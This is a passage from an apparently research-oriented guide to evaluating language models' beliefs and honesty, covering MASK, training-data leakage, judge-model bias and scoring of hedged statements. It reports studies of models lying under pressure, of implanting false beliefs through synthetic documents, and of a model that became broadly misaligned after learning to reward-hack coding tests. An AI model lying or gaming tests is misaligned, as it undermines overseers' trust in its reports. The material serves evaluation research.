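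*Uniformity* requires the same representation to work across subjects, so that a probe developed on cities also works on numbers or job candidates. The evidence counts somewhat against models meeting this requirement, since other researchers found that positive and negative statements about cities could have different "directions of truth" in the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement that better measurement techniques might make easier to meet.

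*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. This standard excludes accurate information that a probe might find but the model never uses. To test for use, researchers alter the activations so that a true sentence is represented as false, then check whether the model's answers get worse in the expected way.

MASK's neutral questions partly test coherence using only the model's outputs, and its accuracy score gives some evidence about accuracy. MASK does not test whether one internal representation covers many subjects or whether the model uses it. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards also allow for degrees of belief, which MASK does not. A model that gives a 60% probability to a cache fault and 40% to its absence is coherent, so its uncertainty is no reason to deny that it has a belief.

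Some critics argue that language models have no beliefs because they only predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans came to track the truth, at least some of the time, because that helped. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that models have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have none.

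The objection matters little when an evaluator only compares a report with the facts, but it matters when the evaluator is judging honesty. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a model with no beliefs cannot lie in the usual sense. For such a model, their honesty score would measure only whether its answers under pressure match the answers it gives without pressure, which is still useful to know.

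### Beliefs that researchers implant

Researchers can test a belief measurement by giving a model a belief and checking whether the measurement detects it. They often instill the belief by training the model further on thousands of invented articles and reports written as if a false claim were true.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used about 56,000 such documents to teach Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score without doing the task. They then questioned the model directly, gave it tasks where the belief was relevant, and tried to argue it out of the belief. For most of these tests, a judge model read descriptions of the true world and the invented one, without being told which was which, and labelled each answer as fitting one of them or as "ambiguous".

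The trained model expressed the implanted belief much more often than the original model on every kind of test, even when challenged. Jose and Stastny then trained it on coding problems that it could pass by cheating. If the model had deeply accepted that cheating was fine, learning to cheat should not have made it behave badly on other tasks. But it became broadly misaligned, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on their misalignment measure across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without training on the documents. The documents had already raised the score on one of the tests before the coding training, but the difference was still significant when that test was excluded.

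A belief can therefore hold up under many rounds of questioning and still not influence the model as expected. The model seems to have held the belief but not used it, though the experiment covered only one base model, and the documents may have been too few to outweigh what the model had learned earlier about cheating.

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. They wanted the model to treat the claim as its own knowledge, so they also checked whether it cited the prompt as its source. About 90% of Qwen3.6-27B's answers followed the false claim, but at most 20% did so without citing the prompt. An answer such as "according to the provided facts, Apple was founded in 1995" may be an accurate account of the prompt, but it is weak evidence of when the model thinks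 Apple was founded.

Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, for following the claim without mentioning the tag. They warn that the reward may only have taught the model to stop mentioning its source, so they also checked its activations for signs of words such as "false" and "wrong". These signs were strong when the original model read a false claim in the tag, and almost absent in the trained models. This is encouraging, but before the reward training, the signs did not predict which false claims the model would defend when a user pushed back.

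### Whether to count ambiguous answers

Both studies use a broad "ambiguous" label for answers that are vague, mix the true and invented accounts, or contain made-up details that match neither. A careful hedge such as "Apple might have been founded in 1995" could get the same label as a confused answer.

Both studies also keep ambiguous answers in the denominator. Jose and Stastny calculate the belief rate by dividing the number of answers that express the implanted belief by the total number of answers. An evaluator could instead drop the ambiguous answers and divide by the rest. The counts below are invented for illustration, and each row shows 100 answers.

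| | Implanted belief | True belief | Ambiguous | Belief rate, ambiguous kept | Belief rate, ambiguous dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40/100 = 40% | 40/50 = 80% |
| Model B | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55/100 = 55% | 55/100 = 55% |
| Model A, if the judge labels unclear answers "true belief" | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40/100 = 40% | 40/100 = 40% |

Model B expresses the implanted false belief more often than model A if the evaluator keeps the ambiguous answers, but less often if the evaluator drops them. The first rate is the share of all answers that express the belief, and the second is the share of only the unambiguous answers.

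The last row shows the effect of changing the judge's instructions. For questions about the consequences of the implanted belief, Jose and Stastny told the judge which account was false, so that an answer without invented details would count as true belief instead of ambiguous. A change like this halves model A's rate if the evaluator drops ambiguous answers, and has no effect if the evaluator keeps them. Keeping them also means that every model is scored on the same questions, which is the reason Sutradhar and Roger give.

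If evaluators keep them, however, a model that learned to hedge would get a lower belief rate even if it believed the false claim as firmly as before, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the model no longer believed it. The safest choice is to publish all three counts, so that readers can calculate either rate.

The same choice reverses a ranking in MASK's published results. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied on 13.1% of examples, was clearly honest on 13.9%, and was evasive or had no belief on the remaining 73%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% and was clearly honest on 47.6%. The official honesty score is the percentage of examples on which the model did not lie, so Llama gets 86.9% and Claude 73.4%. If the score included only examples where the model lied or was clearly honest, Llama would get 51% and Claude 64%.

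Ren and colleagues tried a milder correction, dropping the examples where the model had no belief but keeping the evasive ones. Larger models still tended to be less honest, but the relationship was weaker. It disappeared when they ran each pressure prompt ten times and applied the same correction.

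## Controlling what the model and the judge know

An evaluator can misgrade even a stable belief if they are mistaken about what the model knew. Suppose the engineer exports the crash log after the repair, and its last lines mention a replacement disk. The model reads them and reports that the fault was probably in the disk. An evaluator who thinks the log ends at the crash will credit the model with a good diagnosis. This is *leakage*, where the model receives information the test assumes it lacks. The judge model can also know things the evaluator hasn't allowed for.

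### Recording the two evidence sets

The simplest protection is to write down what each party had and when. For the crash, the record could look like this:

| | Model that diagnosed the crash | Judge model that graded the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Official cutoff and release date | Official cutoff and release date |
| Instructions | Full system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Full grading prompt |
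| Documents | The log, with the time of its last line | The log, the diagnosis and the repair record, each with a date |
| Tools | Every search, with a saved copy of each page | The same, or "none" |
| Time | When it answered | When it graded |

Testers can control every row except training. They can withhold a document, but they can't easily take a fact out of a finished model.

### Why a training cutoff is only a rough guide

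Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training data supposedly ends, and testers often assume that the model knows nothing about later events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers publish these dates to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to guarantee that the model has seen no later data. The date may apply only to the main stage of training, and data from later stages can contain newer facts.

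They asked an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, when Biden met Xi in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting, but when they added a system prompt giving its cutoff as November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove leakage, because the press was already discussing a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day. System prompts can also leak facts directly. One used in Anthropic's chat service reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

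Testers can measure a model's cutoff instead of relying on the official one. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from each month since January 2023, and looked for the month when a model's accuracy finished falling to a lower level. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, this month matched the official cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra it was June 2026, although the official cutoff is 30 April. It was also June for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose official cutoff is 16 February, but that estimate is imprecise, since resampling the questions gave dates from March, which would fit the official cutoff, to June.

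A model's knowledge can also end before its official cutoff. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on dated facts about the US economy. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance on facts from after mid-2021, although its official cutoff is December 2023. An evaluator who assumed that it knew about 2022 would mistake a reasonable hedge for carelessness. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several partial cutoffs in some models, possibly from different stages of training, so no single date marks where those models' knowledge ends.

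An evaluator can't rely on asking the model what it knows. Qian and colleagues gave GPT-5 a choice of possible values for each fact. On facts it couldn't get right by repeating the previous month's figure, it chose correctly 76% of the time, when guessing would give about 27%. But it claimed to know only 38% of the facts in the full set, and it chose the correct value for 61% of those it said it didn't know. For example, it said it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then picked the correct figure of $55.51.

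Testers can't isolate GPT-5's real forecasts by keeping only the facts it says it doesn't know. Among those facts, it was right about 75% of the ones from before its knowledge cutoff, compared with 33% of the ones from after.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Testers also try to remove a model's knowledge by telling it, for example, to answer as if it were May 2023. When Qian and colleagues did this with GPT-5, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%.

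In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models told to ignore an outcome with models that had no way of knowing it. They tested nine models on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. For 201 questions, the outcome came before the earliest training cutoff among the models, so all nine had probably seen the answer. For another 276, it came after the latest cutoff. The researchers ran the questions with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, which was earlier than every outcome. They tried each version with and without a request to reason step by step.

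They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in scores between the two groups of questions. If it had worked, the models should have scored about the same on both. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but just 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training data contains so much about elections and wars.

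The models' written reasoning gave little sign of the problem. Three of the nine were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Their reasoning avoided any mention of later facts 98.8% of the time. Yet when all the models reasoned step by step under the instruction, the gap was 0.097 for the reasoning models and 0.067 for the others. A tester who checked for leakage by reading the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the reasoning models leaked slightly less than the others.

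Human forecasters found the two groups of questions about equally difficult, scoring 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones. The later questions may still have been harder for the models, though. People forecasting in 2025 could read that year's news, whereas a model that used only its pre-2023 knowledge would be about two years out of date. Some of the gap could therefore remain even if the models followed their instructions perfectly.

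Comparing two of the models avoids this difficulty. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, which had the later cutoff, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204. The two did about equally well on questions that neither could have seen, so leakage is the best explanation for the difference. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may follow such instructions better, but a tester shouldn't assume so.

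### Leaks through search and the choice of questions

Search can give a model the answer even if its training did not. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes. For each question, the researchers retrieved about 100 pages, using Google's date filter to exclude pages dated after the question opened. At least one page contained major later information for 71% of the questions, and at least one gave the answer outright for 41%. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figures were 81% and 55%.

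Many of these pages were old but had newer content. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023, and a 2016 article had a sidebar linking to news from December 2023. Other pages displayed the wrong date. Missing information could also reveal the answer. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran covered events up to 2025 without mentioning a war, which strongly suggested that the answer to "Will there be a US-Iran war by 2024?" was no.

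To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues chose 93 questions for which the search had leaked the answer. The model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 when it read only clean pages, hardly better than always saying 50%. Its score improved to 0.108 when it read the pages that leaked most. The average effect across all questions would be smaller, since this sample included only questions with leaked answers.

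Search engines can leak information even when every page is genuinely old, because they rank pages by what people care about now. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. A person searching in 2018 would probably have seen different results.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose a tester in 2025 reuses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is 2025 and that the tester already has the answer can infer that it is "no". Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

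### A leakage audit and its errors

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested a forecasting agent with four defences against leakage. The search engine filtered pages by date, and Gemini 3 Flash then read the results and removed any that contained later information. The agent's data tools also had date limits, and Murphy blocked web addresses that might give the outcome. A different model, Grok 4.1 Fast, checked 2,272 search results to see what the Gemini filter had missed.

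| Grok's verdict | Filter kept the result | Filter removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,354 | 577 |
| Leak | 21 | 320 |

According to Grok's verdicts, the filter caught 94% of the leaks, and only 1.5% of the results it kept were leaks. However, a single leaked page can give away an answer. Of the 76 questions for which the agent searched the web, 14 (18%) had at least one leak among the results the agent received.

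Both models made mistakes. The filter removed a page about typical June weather in Dijon because it mentioned June 2025. Grok flagged a page about conflict in Ethiopia because of a link title dated three days after the cutoff, although the page itself contained nothing that recent. Murphy's figures therefore measure disagreement between the two models, and the true leakage rate could be higher or lower.

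The filter also removed 30% of the clean results, so the agent had less evidence than a forecaster would have had at the time. Paleka and colleagues point out that this can inflate a model's measured accuracy. An article updated after the event may originally have pointed to the wrong outcome, and if it is removed, the model doesn't see a misleading source that a real forecaster would have read.

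*OracleProto* (2026) describes an audit in which a model examined 10,000 search results that had passed a filter and flagged 137 (1.37%) as leaks. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 results that the model had not flagged. This is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 0.3%, or roughly 30 more leaks in the full set, so the true leak rate could be as high as about 1.7%.

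Neither audit of search results can detect what a model remembers from training. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes splitting the model's stated reasons into claims and checking the date of each. This would catch a model that cites a later event, but not one that uses such knowledge without mentioning it, as the models in the simulated-ignorance study appear to have done.

### When the judge disagrees with the answer key

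A judge model should grade by the answer key, even if it learned something different in training. Lee and colleagues replaced the original answers in the key, which hurt GPT-4o's grading far more than GPT-5's. The replacements were mainly either random answers of the same type from the same question set or plausible wrong answers written by GPT-5. For a question about a goalkeeper whose original answer was Gianluigi Buffon, the random replacement was Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer, and the plausible one was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. They kept only replacements that conflicted with the judge's own answer.

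Each judge then graded two sentences, one naming Buffon and one naming the replacement. With the original key, it should accept the first and reject the second, and with the swapped key it should do the opposite. A judge that relied on its memory instead of the key would get 100% with the original key and 0% with the swapped one. A judge that rejected everything would get 50% with either.

Many of the thirteen judges did very badly. On science questions with random swaps, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. Since a judge that rejects everything gets 50%, this one must have accepted some answers that contradicted the key. Plausible swaps usually lowered accuracy less, by 13 points for the same judge. Larger models weren't reliably better, but random swaps lowered accuracy by only 14 points for a version of Qwen-3-30B trained to reason before answering, compared with 49 for the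 ordinary version.

Changing the prompt helped less. A more direct instruction reduced GPT-4o's fall on these questions from 49 points to 34, but asking the model to reason step by step increased the fall to 66. Lee and colleagues found that when the key was wildly implausible, reasoning gave the judge more opportunity to justify its own answer.

Another experiment used questions where the judge's own answer differed from the original key, and made the judge's answer the new key. Accuracy was almost the same with both keys. The judges could therefore follow a swapped key when it matched what they believed, which suggests that their earlier failures came from the conflict between the key and their beliefs, not from trouble understanding the task.

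This is surprising because the original key conflicted with the judge's belief on these questions, so one might expect accuracy with that key to fall. Perhaps the judges held these beliefs only weakly, as they had got the questions wrong. This explanation is consistent with the finding that judges followed the swapped key more readily on facts that change quickly, which they probably knew less firmly, than on facts that never change.

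That is mildly reassuring for judges with outdated knowledge, provided they have a current answer key. Without one, they have to rely on memory. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on 115 questions about law that had changed after their cutoffs. Answering from memory, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and ChatGPT 5.1 scored between 0.08 and 0.21 out of 1 on legal reasoning and on applying the right version of the law. With relevant statutes retrieved from a curated collection, they scored between 0.78 and 0.88. These models were answering questions, not grading, but a judge that relied on the same memory would probably reject many correct answers.

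It is less clear how much such conflicts still affect newer judges. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found that GPT-5.2 had trouble keeping a passage's claims separate from its own knowledge. When they told it to answer questions using only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower if the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted its beliefs than if the passage agreed with them. When they told it to ignore the passage and use only its own knowledge, its accuracy fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradictory one.

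In a separate test of grading on 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.90 between the humans. In one case the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the answer key was "Yes". The graded answer said yes, following a passage that also recommended motor oil and sandpaper. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although its task was only to compare the answer with the key.

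Sun and colleagues suspect that stronger models could be more biased as judges. Lee and colleagues' results for GPT-5 suggest otherwise. Those results come from actual grading, whereas the GPT-5.2 figures come from multiple-choice questions. An evaluator should therefore test the judge it plans to use. Hedging words in an answer can also affect how a judge grades it, which is a separate source of error.

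### When the judge trusts an incomplete record

Judges can also rely too much on what they are given. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges notice that an answer cites an outdated document, using 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The judge received an answer citing the old standard, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. In some versions it also received a line from a record of replacements. A catch counted only if the judge's reason was that a newer document had replaced the cited one.

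With a correct record, every judge caught at least 47 of the 48 errors. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | With the incomplete record | Record labelled "unverified note" | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
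|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Gemini caught almost every error when it had only the documents, but almost none once it had the record. Most of the missed answers passed without comment. Replacing "in force" with the true statement "no replacement recorded" helped little, as Gemini then caught 6 of the 24 and GPT-5.5 caught 10.

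With the warning, three of the judges again caught most of the wrong answers, but false alarms also returned. The test included 48 correct answers citing older standards that newer ones had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged none of these when it had the incomplete record, 8 when the warning was added, and 8 when it had no record. The warning seems to have made the judges disregard the record instead of weighing it against the documents.

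These judges followed a record over the evidence in front of them, whereas many of Lee and colleagues' judges followed their memory over the key. An evaluator therefore can't assume which way a judge will err. In the crash-log case, a repair record might leave out the cache because nobody inspected it. A judge could take the omission as evidence that the cache was healthy and mark "the fault might be in the cache" as a mistake.

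### A procedure for controlling both evidence sets

1. Choose questions whose answers became known after the model's release. If the developer doesn't change the model afterwards, its training can't include those answers, though system prompts and searches still can. If there are too few such questions, measure the model's cutoff and leave a margin of a few months.

2. Date-stamp both evidence sets and save copies. For the crash, this means keeping the exact log, checking that it ends before the repair began, and saving the system prompt. If the model needs to search, let it search a collection of pages saved before the answer was known, not the live web.

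3. Audit what the model saw. Have a second model look for leaks, and have people check a sample of the results it passed as well as those it flagged. Report the share of questions with a leak, not just the share of pages.

4. Give the judge the model's evidence as well as the key, but in separate runs. In one run, it sees the log and the diagnosis and grades whether the log supported the claim. In the other, it also sees the repair record and grades whether the claim was accurate. Showing it everything at once and telling it to ignore the repair record would be another attempt at simulated ignorance, and would probably fail in the same way. If the repair record may be incomplete, say so in the prompt, and expect some extra false alarms.

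5. Run swapped-key controls on the judge. Take about a hundred questions, replace each key with a wrong answer, write one response that matches the old key and one that matches the new, and publish the fall in grading accuracy alongside the model's score. A hundred questions would expose a fall as large as GPT-4o's, but not reliably one as small as GPT-5's. If the fall is large, use a different judge, or leave the comparison with the key to ordinary code, as in MASK.

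## Converting hedged words into probabilities

Calculating a Brier score requires a probability, and "the fault might be in the cache" doesn't state one. To score the sentence, an evaluator has to estimate its *decisiveness*, the probability that a reader would give the claim judging only by its wording. Decisiveness can differ from the model's confidence. For example, if a model is 90% sure of a claim but writes "might", the sentence has low decisiveness.

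Researchers who study political forecasting faced this problem long before language models, because intelligence analysts also tend to write "likely" instead of "70%".

### The Inferred Probability Method

*Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) describes a four-step method for scoring forecasts as vague as "has a fair chance".

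1. Someone lists every unconditional forecast in a document, staying close to the original wording.
2. Several readers study the document and write down the probability it conveys for each event, setting aside their own opinions. The researchers average these figures.
3. Other people, who see neither the document nor the probabilities, research whether each event happened.
4. The researchers score the averages against the outcomes, as they would score any numerical forecast.

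A US intelligence estimate from January 2007 said that Syria "continues to provide safe haven" for Iraqi Baathists. The sentence has no probability word, but three readers inferred probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.70 that Syria would keep doing so over the next two and a half years. Syria did, so the average of 0.85 was off by 0.15. The same estimate called Turkey "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq. Readers gave that probabilities of 0.70, 0.30 and 0.50, and the two people who checked the outcome disagreed about whether it had happened.

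Lehner and colleagues applied the method to 237 forecasts from 14 documents: nine from the private intelligence company Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's and two declassified US estimates. Three readers went through all the documents. On the 201 forecasts that all three rated, their intraclass correlation was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. One reader's probabilities averaged 0.71 and another's averaged 0.62. The outcome checkers agreed 79% of the time, and 187 forecasts had a usable outcome.

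The documents were quite well calibrated. Of the 51 forecasts that readers put at about 0.9, for instance, 41 came true. Yet the inferred probabilities missed the outcomes by 0.356 on average, which looks poor when answering 0.5 every time would miss by 0.5. Both results are possible because the documents were mostly about difficult questions and events their writers thought likelier than not. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 75% every time will miss by 0.25 on three quarters of the forecasts and 0.75 on the rest, an average of 0.375. An evaluator who tests a language model only on hard questions should expect similarly large errors, even if the model's hedges are perfectly calibrated.

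The readers did most of their work years after the events, so they might have read more confidence into forecasts they knew had come true. To check for this, Lehner and colleagues had them read three forecasts for 2011 near the start of the period. Accuracy was no worse than on comparable older documents, which suggests that hindsight had little effect. However, the check is weak because one of the three documents, on Sudan, may have made easier predictions. Of its 16 events with known outcomes, 14 never happened, and readers had given those an average probability of only 0.075.

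A later study was less encouraging. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 US intelligence reports and posted them as questions on a prediction market open to the intelligence community. For each question, one to four experienced analysts inferred a probability from the reports. The average error was 0.416 for the inferred probabilities and 0.302 for the market's. The market had newer information, but when the readers also took current events into account, their error fell only to 0.394. The readers' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, as only eight of the 24 forecasts they put at around 70% came true.

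It is hard to tell how much of this error came from the reports and how much from the readers. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the readings differed by 0.5 or more. The readers' own opinions had a small influence. Their readings fell on the same side of the group average as their personal forecasts 61% of the time, when 50% would indicate no influence. Stastny and Lehner argue that if readings vary widely, the report didn't really make a forecast. An evaluator could treat a model's answer the same way and report the spread of readings along with the score.

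### How people read individual words

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined earlier research on human readers into a list of 115 expressions. These are some of the entries:

| Expression | Average reading | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| "probable" | 0.68 | 2,311 |
| "likely" | 0.66 | 2,227 |
| "I think it's ..." | 0.63 | 96 |
| "It's ..., I think" | 0.52 | 96 |
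| "may" | 0.50 | 27 |
| "could be" | 0.47 | 96 |
| "possible" | 0.46 | 2,663 |

The list doesn't include "might" or "probably", so an evaluator has to use the figures for "may" or "could be" for "might", and the figures for "probable" for "probably". The figures for "I think" also need some caution, because they probably come from a study that used a seven-point scale. Duan and colleagues converted that scale to run from 0 to 1, so nobody in the study said "63%".

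The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. Lehner and colleagues mention an earlier study in which readings of "likely" ranged from 0.3 to 0.8. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) showed 94 people in the US sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", and asked how probable Maria thought it was. The study tested 14 expressions, and people answered in steps of five percentage points. On average, the most common answer for an expression made up only 28% of responses.

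"Possible" is especially vague. A 1990 review by Mosteller and Youtz covered 20 studies and found broad agreement on most expressions, but readings of "possible" split into one group near zero and another near 50%, so an average of 46% describes neither group well. Perhaps the first group took it to mean "not ruled out" and the second "could go either way". "Might" also says only that something is possible, so it is probably about as vague, though none of this research tested it directly.

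### Judge models as readers

Few evaluators can pay people to read thousands of answers, so many use a judge model. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), for example, uses a judge to split each response into separate assertions and rate how decisive each one is, on a scale based on human readings of 35 common expressions. It then compares decisiveness with the answering model's own certainty to measure what researchers call faithfulness.

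Belem and colleagues gave ten models the same task as their human participants. Seven of the models matched the participants' collective readings better than the average participant did, though their answers varied less than people's.

The models did worse when they knew whether the statement was true. Belem and colleagues replaced the statements about strangers' pets with trivia, such as the capital of Peru, and again asked what the speaker believed. On average, the six best models assigned the same expression a probability 7 percentage points lower when the statement was false than when it was true. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference.

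This bias makes hedged reports look more accurate than they are. Suppose an unbiased judge reads "possible" as 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. A judge with access to the answer and a 49.5-point gap might instead read it as about 0.75 if the claim is true and 0.25 if it is false. The squared error falls to about 0.06 in both cases. The report then looks like a well-informed forecast, although all the information came from the judge. Lehner and colleagues worried about the same effect in readers who knew how events had turned out.

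Evaluators should hide the answer key from the judge that converts the hedge into a probability. The judge may still know the answer from training, so replacing the claim with a placeholder is safer, as in "the fault might be in component A". This removes some context that a human reader would use, and it doesn't help if the rest of the answer gives the claim away.

More recent models interpret isolated words fairly well. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign probabilities to 11 expressions. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do. The largest difference was again for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. The models' figures were also somewhat higher for most other words, including "unlikely".

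Asking for an explanation made most readings more consistent, but several of the stronger models became less consistent on "possible". A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, sometimes failed to follow the task. In one response it gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it was estimating how often the text of the prompt would occur.

Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a word and then, in a separate query, turn the word back into a number. GPT-5.5's final number was within 4.5 points of the original on average. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-14B and GPT-5.4 nano were off by more than 26 points on average, while answering 50 every time would give an average error of 25. A small model may therefore be a poor choice of judge, even if it costs less. The study presented the words without statements, so it doesn't show whether newer models' own beliefs still affect how they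 interpret hedged words.

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024) used English and Chinese prompts to compare models with human surveys. Belem and colleagues caution that words like "probable" may mean different things in the two languages, so a table of how Americans interpret these words may not be a reliable standard for Chinese answers.

The probability that readers take a hedge to mean is easy to confuse with a value fitted to how often a model is right when it uses that hedge. Duan and colleagues calculated such fitted values for GPT-4o. On science questions, the value for "very likely" was 0.355, compared with 0.853 for human readers. They take this gap as evidence that the model and people attach different meanings to the phrase. But a model could understand "very likely" exactly as people do and still be wrong most of the time when it says it. Scoring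 the model with these fitted values would hide that overconfidence, because the values already reflect the outcomes.

### Using several model readers

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) use three small models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) to estimate how readers would interpret a sentence on average and how much they would disagree. Each model rates the sentence three times from 0 to 100. The prompt includes a list of hedges that people have rated, with the mean and standard deviation for each, and an instruction to ignore any knowledge of the claim.

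The researchers then fit a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1, to the nine ratings. Two numbers, α and β, determine its shape. If the ratings have mean m and variance v, then

α / (α + β) = m and α + β = m(1 − m)/v − 1.

When a beta distribution is fitted to the probabilities readers assign to a hedged word, its mean is the typical reading and α + β measures how closely readers agree. With a mean of 0.4, α + β is 23 if the standard deviation is 0.1, but only about 1.7 if the standard deviation is 0.3.

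The ensemble's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings. This is a good result, but the human-rated hedges in the prompt came from the same earlier study as the test, which gave the ensemble an advantage. The ratings could also all be too high or too low, because rank correlation only measures their order. Belem and colleagues found that models vary less than people, so the spread of the nine model ratings may understate how much people would disagree.

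The prompt also tells the models to give a score near 100 if the sentence firmly says that there isn't enough information to answer. "The log doesn't show the cause" would therefore count as highly confident, though it doesn't support a cache fault as the cause. An evaluator who wants the probability of a claim would need to remove such answers first.

### How the reading changes the score

Suppose the model says "the fault might be in the cache". The table shows the claim's Brier score under different readings of "might". Reading "might" as a probability p gives a score of p² if the claim is false and (1 − p)² if it is true.

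| Reading of "might" | Cache not at fault | Cache at fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 to 0.6, best and worst case | 0.01 to 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.81 |
| 0.1 to 0.6, using the midpoint of 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 to 0.6, averaged over readers spread evenly across the range | 0.14 | 0.44 |

In the crash-log case the claim is false, and the penalty for reading "might" as 0.5 is nearly three times the penalty for reading it as 0.3. This choice can change which model ranks higher. If a second model had put the chance that the fault is in the cache at 40%, its penalty would be 0.16. The first model's penalty is lower than that if "might" means 0.3 and higher if it means 0.5.

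Reading a hedged word as a low probability improves the model's score when the claim is false and worsens it when the claim is true. Over many "might" claims, a reading of 0.3 gives a better total score than 0.5 if fewer than 40% of the claims are true, and a worse one if more are. An evaluator who chooses the reading after seeing the outcomes can therefore push the score in either direction, so evaluators should choose it beforehand.

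The last two rows differ because readers disagree. If y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, Yeh and colleagues give the average squared error as

(average reading − y)² + variance of the readings.

Here the variance is 0.5²/12, or about 0.02, which adds a small penalty when the model uses a word that different people understand differently. Absolute error, which Lehner and colleagues used, has no such penalty. Readings of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 have an average error of 0.5 whether or not the event happens, the same as if all three readers had said 0.5.

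### Numbers, a fixed vocabulary or a range

The simplest remedy is to ask the model for a number. As Stastny and Lehner point out, readers of a report that said "70% chance" would be unlikely to infer a different probability. Some forecasters object that numbers suggest more precision than forecasters have. Petridis and colleagues cite a study in which models' stated confidence was close to the maximum whether or not the answer was right. But that is a fault in the model, which a test of its beliefs ought to reveal. A more serious drawback is that the number may not match the model's ordinary prose. If the engineer only ever sees "might", a good score for "35%" doesn't show that she was well informed.

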